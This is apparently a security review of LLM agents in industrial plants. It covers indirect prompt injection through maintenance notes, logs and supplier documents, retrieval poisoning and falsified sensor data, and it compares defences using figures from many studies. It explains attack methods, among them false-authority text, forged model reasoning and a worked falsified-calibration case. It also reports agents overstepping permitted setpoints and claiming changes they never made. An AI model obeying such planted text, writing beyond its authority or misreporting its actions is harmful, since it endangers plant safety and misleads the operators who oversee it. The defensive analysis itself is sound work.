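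When one model asked the user to confirm what a command meant, the researchers counted this as an error because their scoring treated any question as a failure to act. That makes sense in a test of whether models interpret commands correctly, but a plant that chose its model by this score would favor models that act without checking what an unclear command means.

They then moved the system to a real machine on which a robot sprays polymer onto bundles of wire. After a spoken command, the agent could change settings such as speed and spraying pressure. It could also start a complete sequence, such as wiping the nozzle, by writing the sequence's name into a variable that the PLC recognises. This agent therefore has two grades of access, since it can both trigger approved routines and write settings directly. Each setting has a stored minimum and maximum that the model can read, but the paper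 does not say whether the PLC rejects values outside that range.

The design's weakest point is that it puts the machine's address and any credentials needed to connect in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads with every request. An attacker who got the model to repeat those instructions could connect to the machine without the agent. Hofmann and colleagues see it as an advantage that one central MCP server could let LLMs in any department read and write machine variables. Each of those LLMs would be another route to the machine. They mention that developers could add safety levels or human approvals, but they did not build either.

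### Agents joined to a digital twin

In a University of Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) places a digital twin between the agents and a laboratory production system. The twin is a software replica kept synchronized with the real equipment. Software translates raw PLC signals into text descriptions of events, such as the arrival of a workpiece at a holder. The agents read these descriptions and reply with a command in a fixed format. A command handler matches the command to one of the twin's services, which calls the real machine through OPC UA or the robot's own software.

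In Xia's production system, a command to the digital twin moves hardware. Some other twins are only simulations, and an agent connected to one can do little harm. Anyone drawing a path map therefore has to find out where the twin's commands end up. They also have to find out who can change the rules that turn signals into events, because the agents get information about the plant only through those events.

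Of the process plans that the agents made for 50 user requests, 88% ran successfully. A separate test compared the agents' commands with the correct ones in 100 situations. Without special training, GPT-4o was right every time in routine operation but only 41% of the time in exceptions such as a missing part or a failed sensor. After training on examples from the system, it was right every time in both. Xia warns that such training suits cases where engineers know what inputs to expect. An attacker would look for inputs they did not expect, so the result may be weak evidence of security.

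Xia wants people to supervise these systems and puts safety checks first among topics for further research. Xia does not mention attackers when discussing the thesis's limits and future work.

### An agent with its hand on real setpoints

The published system most similar to the tank agent writes directly to the equipment, which is two grades beyond advice. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant of the kind that supplies very dry air to industrial rooms. In one task, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber by adjusting a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%.

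Every command went through one program that could refuse it. The program checked whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed something, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. Over 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands and the program refused 25. In 15 of those refusals, the agent had tried to change a setpoint it was not allowed to change. This was partly by design, since the researchers had not told it which one was allowed. But in 11 of the 15, it had picked the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting along with the permitted one, so an agent can overstep its authority by following good engineering advice.

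The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. In at least four runs, they also reported setpoint changes they had never made, so a plant should take its record of changes from the write path rather than from the agent's reports.

Even when an agent has a single, well-guarded write path, others can still change the plant's setpoints, so mapping only the agent's path is not enough. In one past incident at the plant, which the researchers reused as a diagnosis exercise, a series of setpoint changes came from outside the server that hosts the agent. Operators can also change setpoints through the supervisory software.

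None of these five evaluations included an attacker. Joo and Kim's checks would restrict a hijacked agent as well as a mistaken one, but nobody has tried to defeat them in a published test.

### How many agents are in real plants

Few systems in the research literature are as mature as Joo and Kim's. Henkel and colleagues counted eight full prototypes or later-stage systems among 88 publications, but this count is approximate because they often had to infer a system's maturity from how its developers had tested it.

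Many of the 88 systems are outside factories. The largest group, with 34 publications, covers power grids, IT operations, transport and similar networks, and another 28 publications concern engineering and design. Only 19 are about controlling production, and 7 are about logistics. A plant manager who hears that agents have been deployed should ask what they are used for.

Security receives little attention in this literature. Of the 308 limitations that the reviewers recorded, 16 concerned privacy or security, including leaked data and prompt injection, while 44 concerned poor evidence that a system would work elsewhere. Henkel and colleagues caution that how often authors mention a problem does not show how serious it is. The low count for security may only mean that few developers looked for such problems.

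The search ended in September 2025, so it doesn't cover a year in which models improved quickly. It would also miss any agent that a plant operator doesn't know it is using.

### Agents that nobody approved

An engineer may install an AI assistant on a laptop to summarise logs or write reports. The assistant runs with the logged-in user's permissions. If the engineer has an open session with the SCADA system or a remote-access portal, the assistant may be able to use that session too. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* calls this "shadow AI access" and points out that AI features may also be added to office software the company has already approved.

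The article describes two invented cases. In one, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up a slow laptop. It deletes large, apparently unused files from a shared drive, but these are production records that the plant has to keep for compliance. In the other, a technician loses her connection to a remote engineering system after a software update. She removes the update on the assistant's advice, which restores the connection but reopens the security hole that the update had closed.

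This is an opinion piece in the trade press, and it gives no figures on how often such things happen. The mechanism needs no special evidence, though, because software on a laptop ordinarily acts with its user's permissions. Nobody has assigned the assistant an authority grade, so in effect it has the engineer's. It could be a better target for an attacker than an official agent, because it may read email and web pages all day and can reach whatever the engineer can, which may include the tools for loading new code onto a PLC.

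A path map that starts from a list of approved agents will miss an unapproved assistant. It is better to start at the equipment and work outwards, listing every account and computer that can change something, and then check what software runs there. For the tank, that means checking the maintenance engineer's laptop as well as the server that hosts the setpoint agent. The article recommends limiting each account to what its owner needs and dividing the network into zones. These measures also limit what an undiscovered assistant can do.

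## Tracing the text that outsiders can put in front of the agent

A map of the tank agent's paths to the equipment shows what the agent could change. An assessor also needs a map of how text reaches the model from the people who can write it. In the tank system, for example, whatever a contractor writes in a maintenance note reaches the model unchanged.

### How an injection works

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the agent's ordinary input. A plant can limit this by controlling who may talk to the agent. Indirect injection involves three parties, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) sets out: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls only the source. On the tank, an attack would go like this:

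1. Someone adds a sentence to a maintenance note.
2. Days later, an operator asks the agent for the next batch's setpoint.
3. The agent's program fetches the note and puts it in the prompt, beside the operator's request and the standing instructions.
4. The model generates its reply from all of this text, and the added sentence changes the value it proposes.
5. The operator sees an ordinary-looking answer to an ordinary request.

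According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker can target an agent without logging in to it by placing content somewhere the agent will look, such as a document, a database record or another program's reply. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that an attacker can seed the same text in many documents and reach several agents at once. Text planted in a supplier's data sheet would spread this way if dozens of customers downloaded it, with no further work by the attacker.

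### Why a label does not settle who is speaking

Developers use tags to mark the parts of a prompt, such as the standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning and the results from tools. They also train models to obey the user and treat tool results as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model represents the text internally.

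Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags, so any consistent difference in a model's internal activity had to come from the tag. They trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. When they then put real user messages in the tag for tool results, the classifier still rated the messages 76% to 88% likely to be user text across four open models. Text that sounds like a user's request is therefore represented inside the model as one, even when it is labelled as something else.

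The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a secret file. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it, for example by claiming that the user had written it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text.

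A stronger attack imitated the model's own reasoning. On most of the models, ordinary injected commands worked in 0% to 2% of attempts, and forged reasoning raised this to between 56% and 70%. In a separate chat test, rewriting the forged reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, which leaves them open to unfamiliar ones. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

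Maintenance notes are a hard case even for a model that reads labels perfectly, because they legitimately contain instructions. "Keep the mixer below 40 rpm until the bearing is replaced" is both an order and a fact about the plant that the agent needs. A false statement can also do damage without giving an order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even if instructions are separated from data, false data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call. For the tank agent, that argument would be the setpoint.

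### Industrial carriers

Most plant documents pass through several hands before an agent reads them. The table lists the usual carriers and who could alter each one.

| Carrier | Who can write the text | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier data sheets | The supplier, or anyone who alters the file on its way | To extract limits and material properties |
| Manuals and code examples | Vendors, integrators, authors of downloaded files | To answer a technician's or programmer's question |
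| Work orders and maintenance notes | Technicians, contractors, remote-support staff | To learn the condition of the equipment |
| Alarm comments | Operators on any shift | To explain a recurring alarm |
| Device and variable names | Machine builders, integrators, anyone who edits the configuration | To find the right measurement |
| Log fields | Anyone whose input a program records, such as an attempted user name | To diagnose a fault or an intrusion |
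| Documents in a retrieval store | Anyone who may add a file to the collection | To find passages relevant to a question |
| Long-term memory | The agent, using any of the sources above | To recall earlier work |

Names are easy to miss because they don't look like documents. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes a system that connects to a plant's OPC UA servers, lists the data points they publish and has an LLM propose which process step each one belongs to. Names that a machine builder chose years ago thus become input to the model. Hofmann and colleagues put variable names in their voice-control agent's system prompt, the part of the input that models learn to treat as most authoritative. A name is short, but it can hold a brief instruction. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, uses file names as one of its carriers for such instructions.

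### Poisoned stores and memories

A plant's manuals rarely fit into one prompt, so many agents use retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits the documents into passages, finds the few that best match each question and adds only those to the prompt. To poison this document collection, an attacker needs a passage that the search will return for the target question and that will steer the answer. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an attack called PoisonedRAG is designed to meet both conditions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the version with the fewest requirements, in which the attacker has no access to the internals of the search model or the LLM and uses another LLM to write the passage.

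*ToxicRAG* (2026) tests single-shot poisoning. Its experiments used public academic benchmarks and local document indexes, not production systems. In a plant's library, a false passage about a valve would often compete with true ones from the manual and past work orders, so success rates there could be quite different.

Outsiders can also mislead coding assistants by poisoning the code manuals that the assistants retrieve and follow. *ImportSnare* (2025) studies this attack. An engineering assistant that looks up vendor manuals while editing PLC code could copy a poisoned example into the control logic.

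Poisoned text can also affect every later question that retrieves it, across many sessions. It is harder to remove when the agent saves its own summaries of what it reads. The tank agent reads a maintenance note, saves a summary in the batch log and reads that log before the next batch. If a false sentence gets into the summary, deleting the note won't remove it, and the claim appears under the agent's name instead of the contractor's. A plant can record which documents each summary drew on, so that someone can find and delete everything that came from a poisoned document.

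### False facts in factory paperwork

The most direct evidence on industrial documents comes from Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. They had five models turn source documents into structured output for six tasks:

- product records for digital product passports, which the EU will soon require for many goods;
- hazard summaries from safety data sheets;
- maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes;
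- compliance data from suppliers' quotes;
- quality inspection reports;
- customs classifications from shipping manifests.

The researchers placed the malicious text at a random point in the source document or at the end of the prompt. They wrote it to do one of five things: override the original instructions, suppress a piece of information, falsify a fact, break the required output structure, or leak something confidential. A program then searched each output for signs that the attack had worked.

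The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%, but that average depends heavily on the choice of models. They succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Attacks placed inside the document succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to most plants, since a supplier can write a data sheet but can't normally add text to the end of the customer's prompt.

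Falsification was the most successful attack in all six tasks, and it worked in 97% of the maintenance trials. It succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of those with Claude Sonnet, which resisted every override attempt. Overrides were generally the weakest attack, succeeding 47.7% of the time overall. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification resembles normal work, because people often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs correcting.

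Claude Sonnet did not always stop an attack it noticed. In one procurement document, it flagged an attempt to change the quoted price to one cent and used the real price. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place but included the number in the warning.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The source documents were synthetic, and the researchers did not check whether the models' output was correct without an attack. Searching for telltale text could also count an attack as successful when the output quotes a false value only to reject it. The paper lists its Anthropic model as Claude 4.6 Sonnet but reports results for Claude Sonnet 5. It also describes three variants of each attack, which would make 4,500 trials, whereas 3,000 trials would fit two variants. The large gap between falsifications and overrides is more likely to hold up than any single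 rate.

Watson and colleagues say that no earlier literature directly discusses how targeted injections affect these industrial documents. The claim is narrow and does not cover industrial agents in general. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet, had already described an indirect injection against an agent with MCP tools in an OT setting. The post recommends giving agents read-only access by default and treating emails, PDFs and logs as hostile.

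### Hostile text in security logs

Security logs are an unusual way to get text to an agent because attackers routinely write part of them. A server records the web addresses visitors request and the user names they try, so an intruder can put text for an LLM in the same request that carries the attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested what happens when gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, analyses such logs.

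The model's task was to classify a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. For each combination of task, attack and defence, the researchers generated 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and added attack text to one field of each malicious entry. They tried four kinds of text. The first was a plain command to ignore previous instructions, and the second falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator. The third imitated the structure around the log, including a fake end marker and a verdict, and the fourth looked like encoded data.

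The four test conditions were no defence; marking each field as untrusted data; marking plus a keyword filter; and marking plus a fixed output form, such as a choice from a short list of labels. The table gives the percentage of malicious entries for which the two effective attacks succeeded.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
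| Classification | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classification | Imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Plain override commands never worked in classification and reached at most 15% in the other tasks. Text that looked encoded failed everywhere.

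Summaries were the most vulnerable because a summary can mislead by leaving something out. In the case with a 96% success rate, the misleading summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. No summary called the entry benign outright, so a monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all the misleading ones.

In classification, the fixed output form did worse against false authority than marking alone (33% compared with 15%). The margin of error is around 7 to 9 points, so this difference is probably real, but the gap between the filter's 22% and marking's 15% may not be. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the false claim has already influenced the model by the time the form restricts its answer.

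They also built a simple simulator based on older research. It predicted that override commands would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but the success rate against the real model was 0%. A plant that tests its agent only with well-known override phrases could therefore get very reassuring results without learning much about how the agent handles current attacks.

### From security logs to alarm logs

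This experiment's results on summaries carry over best, since operators would naturally ask an LLM to summarise the night's alarms. A false comment saying that a supervisor has already dealt with an alarm could make the LLM leave it out of the summary, much as the false verdicts did in the experiment. Omissions would be at least as dangerous here, because the reader wants to know which of several hundred alarms need attention.

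The delivery route carries over less well to PLC alarms. Anyone on the internet can add text to a public server's log by sending it a request. A PLC alarm usually consists of a time, a device name, a value and a message that an engineer wrote when setting up the system. An outsider would need a way to change the comments, names or configuration. The success rates don't transfer either, because they come from one model that read synthetic IT logs one entry at a time and had no tools.

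*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that did have tools. Shah planted 32 malicious texts in cloud-computing logs and related records and let eight models issue commands, which his software intercepted. When the models had permission to fix problems, they issued the planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but failed in all five when another attack cited a made-up procedure number.

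A model can also ignore the planted command and still issue a dangerous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injection in 71.9% of trials, but in 19.4% it issued a different dangerous command of its own. With ten harmless texts, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials. Some of these texts recorded completed repairs, as a plant's shift log does every day, so an agent of this kind could repeat last week's repair without any attacker.

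The attacks in *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, are a closer counterpart to attacks through work orders. They appeared in tickets, alerts and written procedures, often as a false approval or emergency. Without a defence, three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. Under a rule in the benchmark's design, which plants could adopt directly, text may describe an approval, but the approval itself has to come from a separate record that the attacker cannot edit.

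### Filters, markings and fixed forms

Nguyen and colleagues first measured how often attacks succeed without defenses. The average success rate was 19.6% across 19 models and 26,220 attacks. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 followed the injected text in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often carried out the attacker's instruction as if it were a necessary step. It still finished the user's job in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

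They then tested five defences on five models, using tasks where attacks had worked especially often, which is why the starting rate in the table is as high as 58.2%. Rates from different studies are not comparable.

| Defence | Study | Success before | Success after | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the instructions | Nguyen and colleagues | 58.2% | 14.3% | One model completed 16.9 points less of its normal work |
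| Marking where text came from | Nguyen and colleagues | 58.2% | 25.7% | Same model lost 18.3 points |
| Marking untrusted text | Shayoni and colleagues | 82.5% | 18.3% | Three small models, one action per case |
| Paraphrasing the text | Nguyen and colleagues | 58.2% | 41.9% | Attacks worked more often on two models |
| Separate model as a filter | Nguyen and colleagues | 58.2% | About 44% | Built to screen chat messages |
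| Second model that never sees the untrusted text | Shayoni and colleagues | 82.5% | 10.0% | One attack in ten still succeeded |
| Marking and keyword filter | Pandey and Bhujang | 26.6% | 13.2% | Average that includes attacks which never worked |
| Marking and fixed output form | Pandey and Bhujang | 26.6% | 11.8% | Same |

Filters have the weakest results. Shah ran his 32 attacks through commercial filters and an open-source classifier. Microsoft's filter and the classifier each caught one, and Google's filter caught none. All of them recognised the same attacks outside the log format, so the surrounding timestamps and service names were enough to hide the attacks. A vendor's detection rate on bare attack phrases is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work on plant records. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove much of what makes a manual or a work order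 useful.

Warnings help more and take almost no effort to add. In Shah's test, telling the models to investigate but not carry out repairs cut the rate at which most of them issued the planted command to zero or close to it, though Llama still issued it in 30% of trials. This warning does little for the tank agent, because that agent only gives advice and an attacker would be trying to change the advice.

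A model may also disregard a warning when a document gives it a reason to. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five models a policy against sharing certain personal data, along with notes claiming that an audit or a product launch required the data. The strictest policy reduced the share of sessions with a violation from 66.7% to 26.7%. The two DeepSeek models never broke this policy, but the three Claude models broke it in 8 of their 18 sessions. These figures are rough because the study had only 120 sessions.

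Marking is limited in a similar way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest why.

Persistence helps the attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated campaigns of 500 rounds in which the attacker adapted after each failure. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds. Only a filter on the model's output prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. Those were direct attacks that tried to extract information, and a program can search a reply for a known secret but can't recognise a wrong setpoint that way.

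*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a contractor writing a maintenance note could not. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

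Few of these tests used the strongest models available at the time, and newer versions have since replaced many of the models. None of the tests tried a defence inside a plant.

### A maintenance note that leads to 92 °C

Suppose the next recipe for the tank calls for 70 °C, and a contractor replaced the temperature sensor last week. A sentence in the job note claims that the new sensor reads 22 degrees too high until someone recalibrates it. The agent adds 22 to 70 and proposes a setpoint of 92 °C, citing the sensor fault.

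The sensor is in fact accurate, so if the operator accepts the proposal, the PLC will heat the liquid to 92 °C, which is 12 degrees above the tank's normal range and would probably ruin the batch. The safety instrumented system would not act unless the temperature overshot to 95 °C.

The note contains no command, so a keyword filter has nothing to remove. Marking the text's source shows that it came from a contractor, but contractors normally provide information about sensors. Warning the agent not to follow instructions in notes doesn't cover false facts, and a fixed output format allows 92 because it is a number. This attack is a falsification, the type that still worked on Claude Sonnet in 45% of Watson and colleagues' trials.

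A second source would help more. Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts across several sources, and here the calibration record would show that the sensor is fine, as long as the contractor can't edit that record too. A second model, like the one in Shayoni and colleagues' test, could provide another check. If it saw the recipe and the proposal but not the note, it would have to judge 92 against 70 without the explanation that makes 92 seem reasonable.

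The operator should be able to see where the explanation came from. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields it used whenever it classifies a log entry as harmless. Ordinary software could display the original sentence, with its author and date, beside the proposal on the tank's screen. The operator could then call the contractor or check the sensor against a handheld thermometer.

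A range check outside the model would reject 92 °C regardless of the note. But if the note had given the error as 8 degrees, the agent would have proposed 78 °C, which is within the tank's normal range but wrong for this recipe.

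## Testing the agent against false measurements

The contractor's note in the last example contained a false claim about an accurate sensor. An attacker can also leave the documents alone and falsify the measurements. Defences against hostile text won't stop this, because a false temperature is only a number.

An attacker could alter the tank's temperature reading at the sensor, on its way to the PLC, or in the historian. If the agent uses a model hosted elsewhere, the attacker could also alter the reading between the agent and that model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes this case for robots, where someone on the network can change either the outgoing sensor data or the commands that come back.

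The effect of a false measurement depends on where it is introduced. If the measurement is changed before it reaches the PLC, both the PLC and the agent receive the false value. If it is changed in the historian, the PLC still holds the tank at a true 70 °C, but the agent receives 62 °C, concludes that the tank is too cold and proposes raising the setpoint to 78 °C. The agent therefore allows a false value in the historian, which might previously have spoiled a report, to influence the setpoint.

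### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection | Replaces or shifts current readings | The agent receives 62 °C when the tank is at 70 °C |
| Replay | Records genuine readings and sends them again later | Readings from a good batch hide an overheated one |
| Denial of service | Floods or jams a network or server, so data arrives late or not at all | The agent proposes a setpoint from a temperature that is two hours old |
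| Adversarial input | Makes small changes calculated to cause an error in a particular AI model | Slightly altered vibration readings make a healthy mixer bearing look worn out |

Replayed values are genuine measurements presented at the wrong time. Adversarial inputs often target a specialised model that the agent uses, such as one that inspects camera images or estimates how long a part will last. The LLM then receives a wrong result from that model, with no particular sign that it is wrong.

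Attackers can now fabricate sensor data as well as copy old data. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can produce new readings that are physically consistent and pass standard anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour.

### An old problem with a new explanation

False measurements affect ordinary controllers just as easily. If the tank's sensor reads 8 degrees low, the PLC will heat the liquid to 78 °C while the operator's screen shows 70 °C. An LLM agent also produces a fluent explanation of the false state.

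Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested LLM explanations of a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each step, an LLM wrote one sentence explaining the program's action. For ten steps, the researchers added 600 MW to the demand readings, which threw the program's estimate off by up to 490 MW. None of the 30 explanations, ten each from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model, questioned the readings. GPT-4o described one increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

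This was a hard test for the models. The error was less than 1% of grid capacity and not far above the program's usual error of 403 MW, so a simple statistical check might have missed it too. The prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications rather than the maths, and each explanation covered a single step, without a longer history for comparison. Raval and colleagues did not test whether operators would believe the explanations, but they cite older research on automation bias, in which people accepted incorrect automated advice without looking for evidence against it.

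Logs may not reveal that an agent received false measurements. In *RIPA* (2026), researchers sent false range-sensor readings to robots controlled by LLMs. The logs remained consistent because the robots responded correctly to obstacles that did not exist. A monitor that only checks whether the model endorsed each command would not detect the false readings.

An operator who sees only a reading of 62 °C on a screen might question the sensor, but has less reason to do so if told that the tank has run 8 degrees cold since the valve was serviced and that a setpoint of 78 °C will compensate.

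### The CrewAI and LangFlow simulation

*Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation*, the source of the weakest of the five reviews, also reports a simulation with all four kinds of attack. Shrestha and colleagues built a factory-monitoring system in two development frameworks: CrewAI, which coordinates several agents with separate roles, and LangFlow, which connects steps in a visual editor. The editor proved too limited, so they moved the LangFlow version to Python.

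Both versions used GPT-4o mini and received simulated temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity readings. The model was prompted to summarise the conditions, judge whether the system was operating normally, and act automatically.

Without attacks, the system classified every reading as normal. When the researchers added attacks, both versions missed all of them. The agents did not check for false readings on their own, but the prompt did not include any warning that readings might be false, so it remains unknown whether they could have checked if asked.

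The researchers then added a detector based on a generative adversarial network, which normally trains one neural network to produce artificial data and another, the discriminator, to tell it from real data. Here the discriminator learned only from normal readings and flagged anything that deviated from them.

| Measure | Meaning | CrewAI | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all readings classified correctly | 0.67 | 0.60 |
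| Precision | Share of alarms that were real attacks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | Share of attacks that raised an alarm | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| False positive rate | Share of normal readings that raised an alarm | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC | Chance that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random normal reading | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The paper's text also gives LangFlow a detection rate of 0.47, while its table gives 0.43. The paper defines detection rate by the same formula as recall, so 0.47 is probably a typing error.

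### Working back to the size of the test

The paper does not state how many readings the test contained, but the rates narrow it down. The smallest whole numbers that fit LangFlow's results are seven attacks, of which the detector caught three, and three normal readings, all of which it passed:

recall = 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43

precision = 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00

accuracy = (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.60

The test may have been larger, since multiples of these numbers would fit as well. But if it held only ten readings, the sample is too small to give precise estimates of the agent's performance. At the 95% confidence level, catching three attacks out of seven is compatible with an actual recall anywhere from 10% to 82%, and raising no false alarms on three normal readings is compatible with an actual false positive rate as high as 63%.

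CrewAI's figures imply that it was tested on about two attacks for every normal reading, while LangFlow's imply seven attacks for every three normal readings. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the two versions must have been tested on different mixes of readings. That undermines the paper's conclusion that CrewAI performed better.

Accuracy is also misleading when most readings are attacks. A program that labeled every reading an attack would have had an accuracy of 0.70 on LangFlow's mix of readings, higher than the detector's 0.60.

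### Why zero false alarms says little

Shrestha and colleagues mistakenly write that a precision of 1.00 shows the detector found every attack. Precision measures how many of a detector's alarms are correct, not how many attacks it misses. Even a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. They later acknowledge that the absence of false alarms could mislead, but still conclude that the detector caught most attacks, when it caught half in one version and fewer than half in the other.

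The paper doesn't report results by attack type, so it is unclear which attacks the detector missed. It attributes the misses to small manipulations that resemble normal readings. Replay could also be a cause, since a detector trained on normal values is unlikely to flag a genuine normal value sent at the wrong time. If the detector caught every injection but missed every replay, an attacker could evade it every time by using replay, and the overall recall of 0.50 would not show this.

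The detector raised an alarm for only half of the attacks, but its AUC of 0.95 means that it nearly always ranked attacks as more suspicious than normal readings. A lower alarm threshold would probably have caught more attacks but also caused some false alarms.

In a plant, though, even a low false positive rate can be a burden because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 readings in a million are false, and that a detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine readings. It would raise 50 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct. Some of the false alarms would come from real faults. Shrestha and colleagues note that their detector could classify a real high temperature as an attack. That mistake is dangerous if the agent then ignores the reading.

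### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A better test lets the attacker adjust to the defence. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports such a test on a maintenance agent for jet engines, using simulated engine data from NASA. A neural network takes the last 30 cycles of sensor readings and estimates how many cycles an engine has left. An LLM then uses the estimate and passages from manuals to decide whether to order immediate maintenance, order an inspection or take no action.

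The attack adds the same small pattern to the sensor readings each time. This shifted the estimate by an average of 65 cycles, which made healthy engines look close to failure.

The researchers' own defence relies on the fact that, as an engine wears, its remaining life can't increase and can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. Their monitor compares each new estimate with up to 30 previously accepted estimates for the same engine, and sends the case to a person if the change is too large. The table shows how often an attack could make a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance. The last column is for an attacker who knows the defence and gets one attempt against an engine whose earlier estimates were not manipulated.

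| Defence | Normal cases sent to a person | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Statistical detector of unusual readings | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Neural network trained on attacked data | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Check on the estimate's uncertainty | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Physical limit on the rate of wear | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical detector performed perfectly against the fixed attack but failed half the time once the attacker adapted, because its threshold does not depend on how far the estimate can move. Testing only the fixed attack would therefore have led to choosing the wrong defence.

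A simple range check on the estimate did not help much either. A hidden attacker could still trigger false alarms in 52.9% of healthy cases.

An attacker can get past the physical limit gradually by making changes small enough to be accepted. Each accepted estimate becomes part of the history used for the next comparison. In an idealised version of this attack, 63.8% of healthy cases could still reach a false alarm. Updating the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles lowered the figure to 48.0%, but with inspections every 50 cycles it was 65.5%.

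The researchers also ran the full agent with Qwen3-14B, an open model. When the agent had only a defensive prompt, the sensor attack led to a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. The physical limit and a second check on the agent's decisions reduced this to 12%.

Used alone, that second check made things worse, raising the figure to 88%. It compared the agent's decision with a fixed maintenance rule, but the rule used the same false estimate. In 102 of 300 attacked cases, the model had cautiously ordered an inspection, which happened to be safe. The check rejected these decisions and instructed the model to order immediate maintenance instead. A check that only verified the data's source made no difference, because the false estimate had arrived through the proper channel.

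Arunkumar and colleagues also found that neighbouring readings are too similar to count as separate tests. They set one version of the monitor to flag 5% of normal cases, assuming the cases were independent, but it flagged 14%. For the tank, an assessor would need about 300 independent normal cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Those cases should come from different batches, recipes and seasons, not from five minutes of readings taken every second.

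### Redundant sensors, timestamps and physics

None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. Arunkumar and colleagues ran only open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the other named models are small or several generations old. A newer model might notice more inconsistencies, particularly if it can request other measurements. But no model can work out the true state if everything it receives is consistent with a false one, so the plant has to supply evidence that the attacker can't also change.

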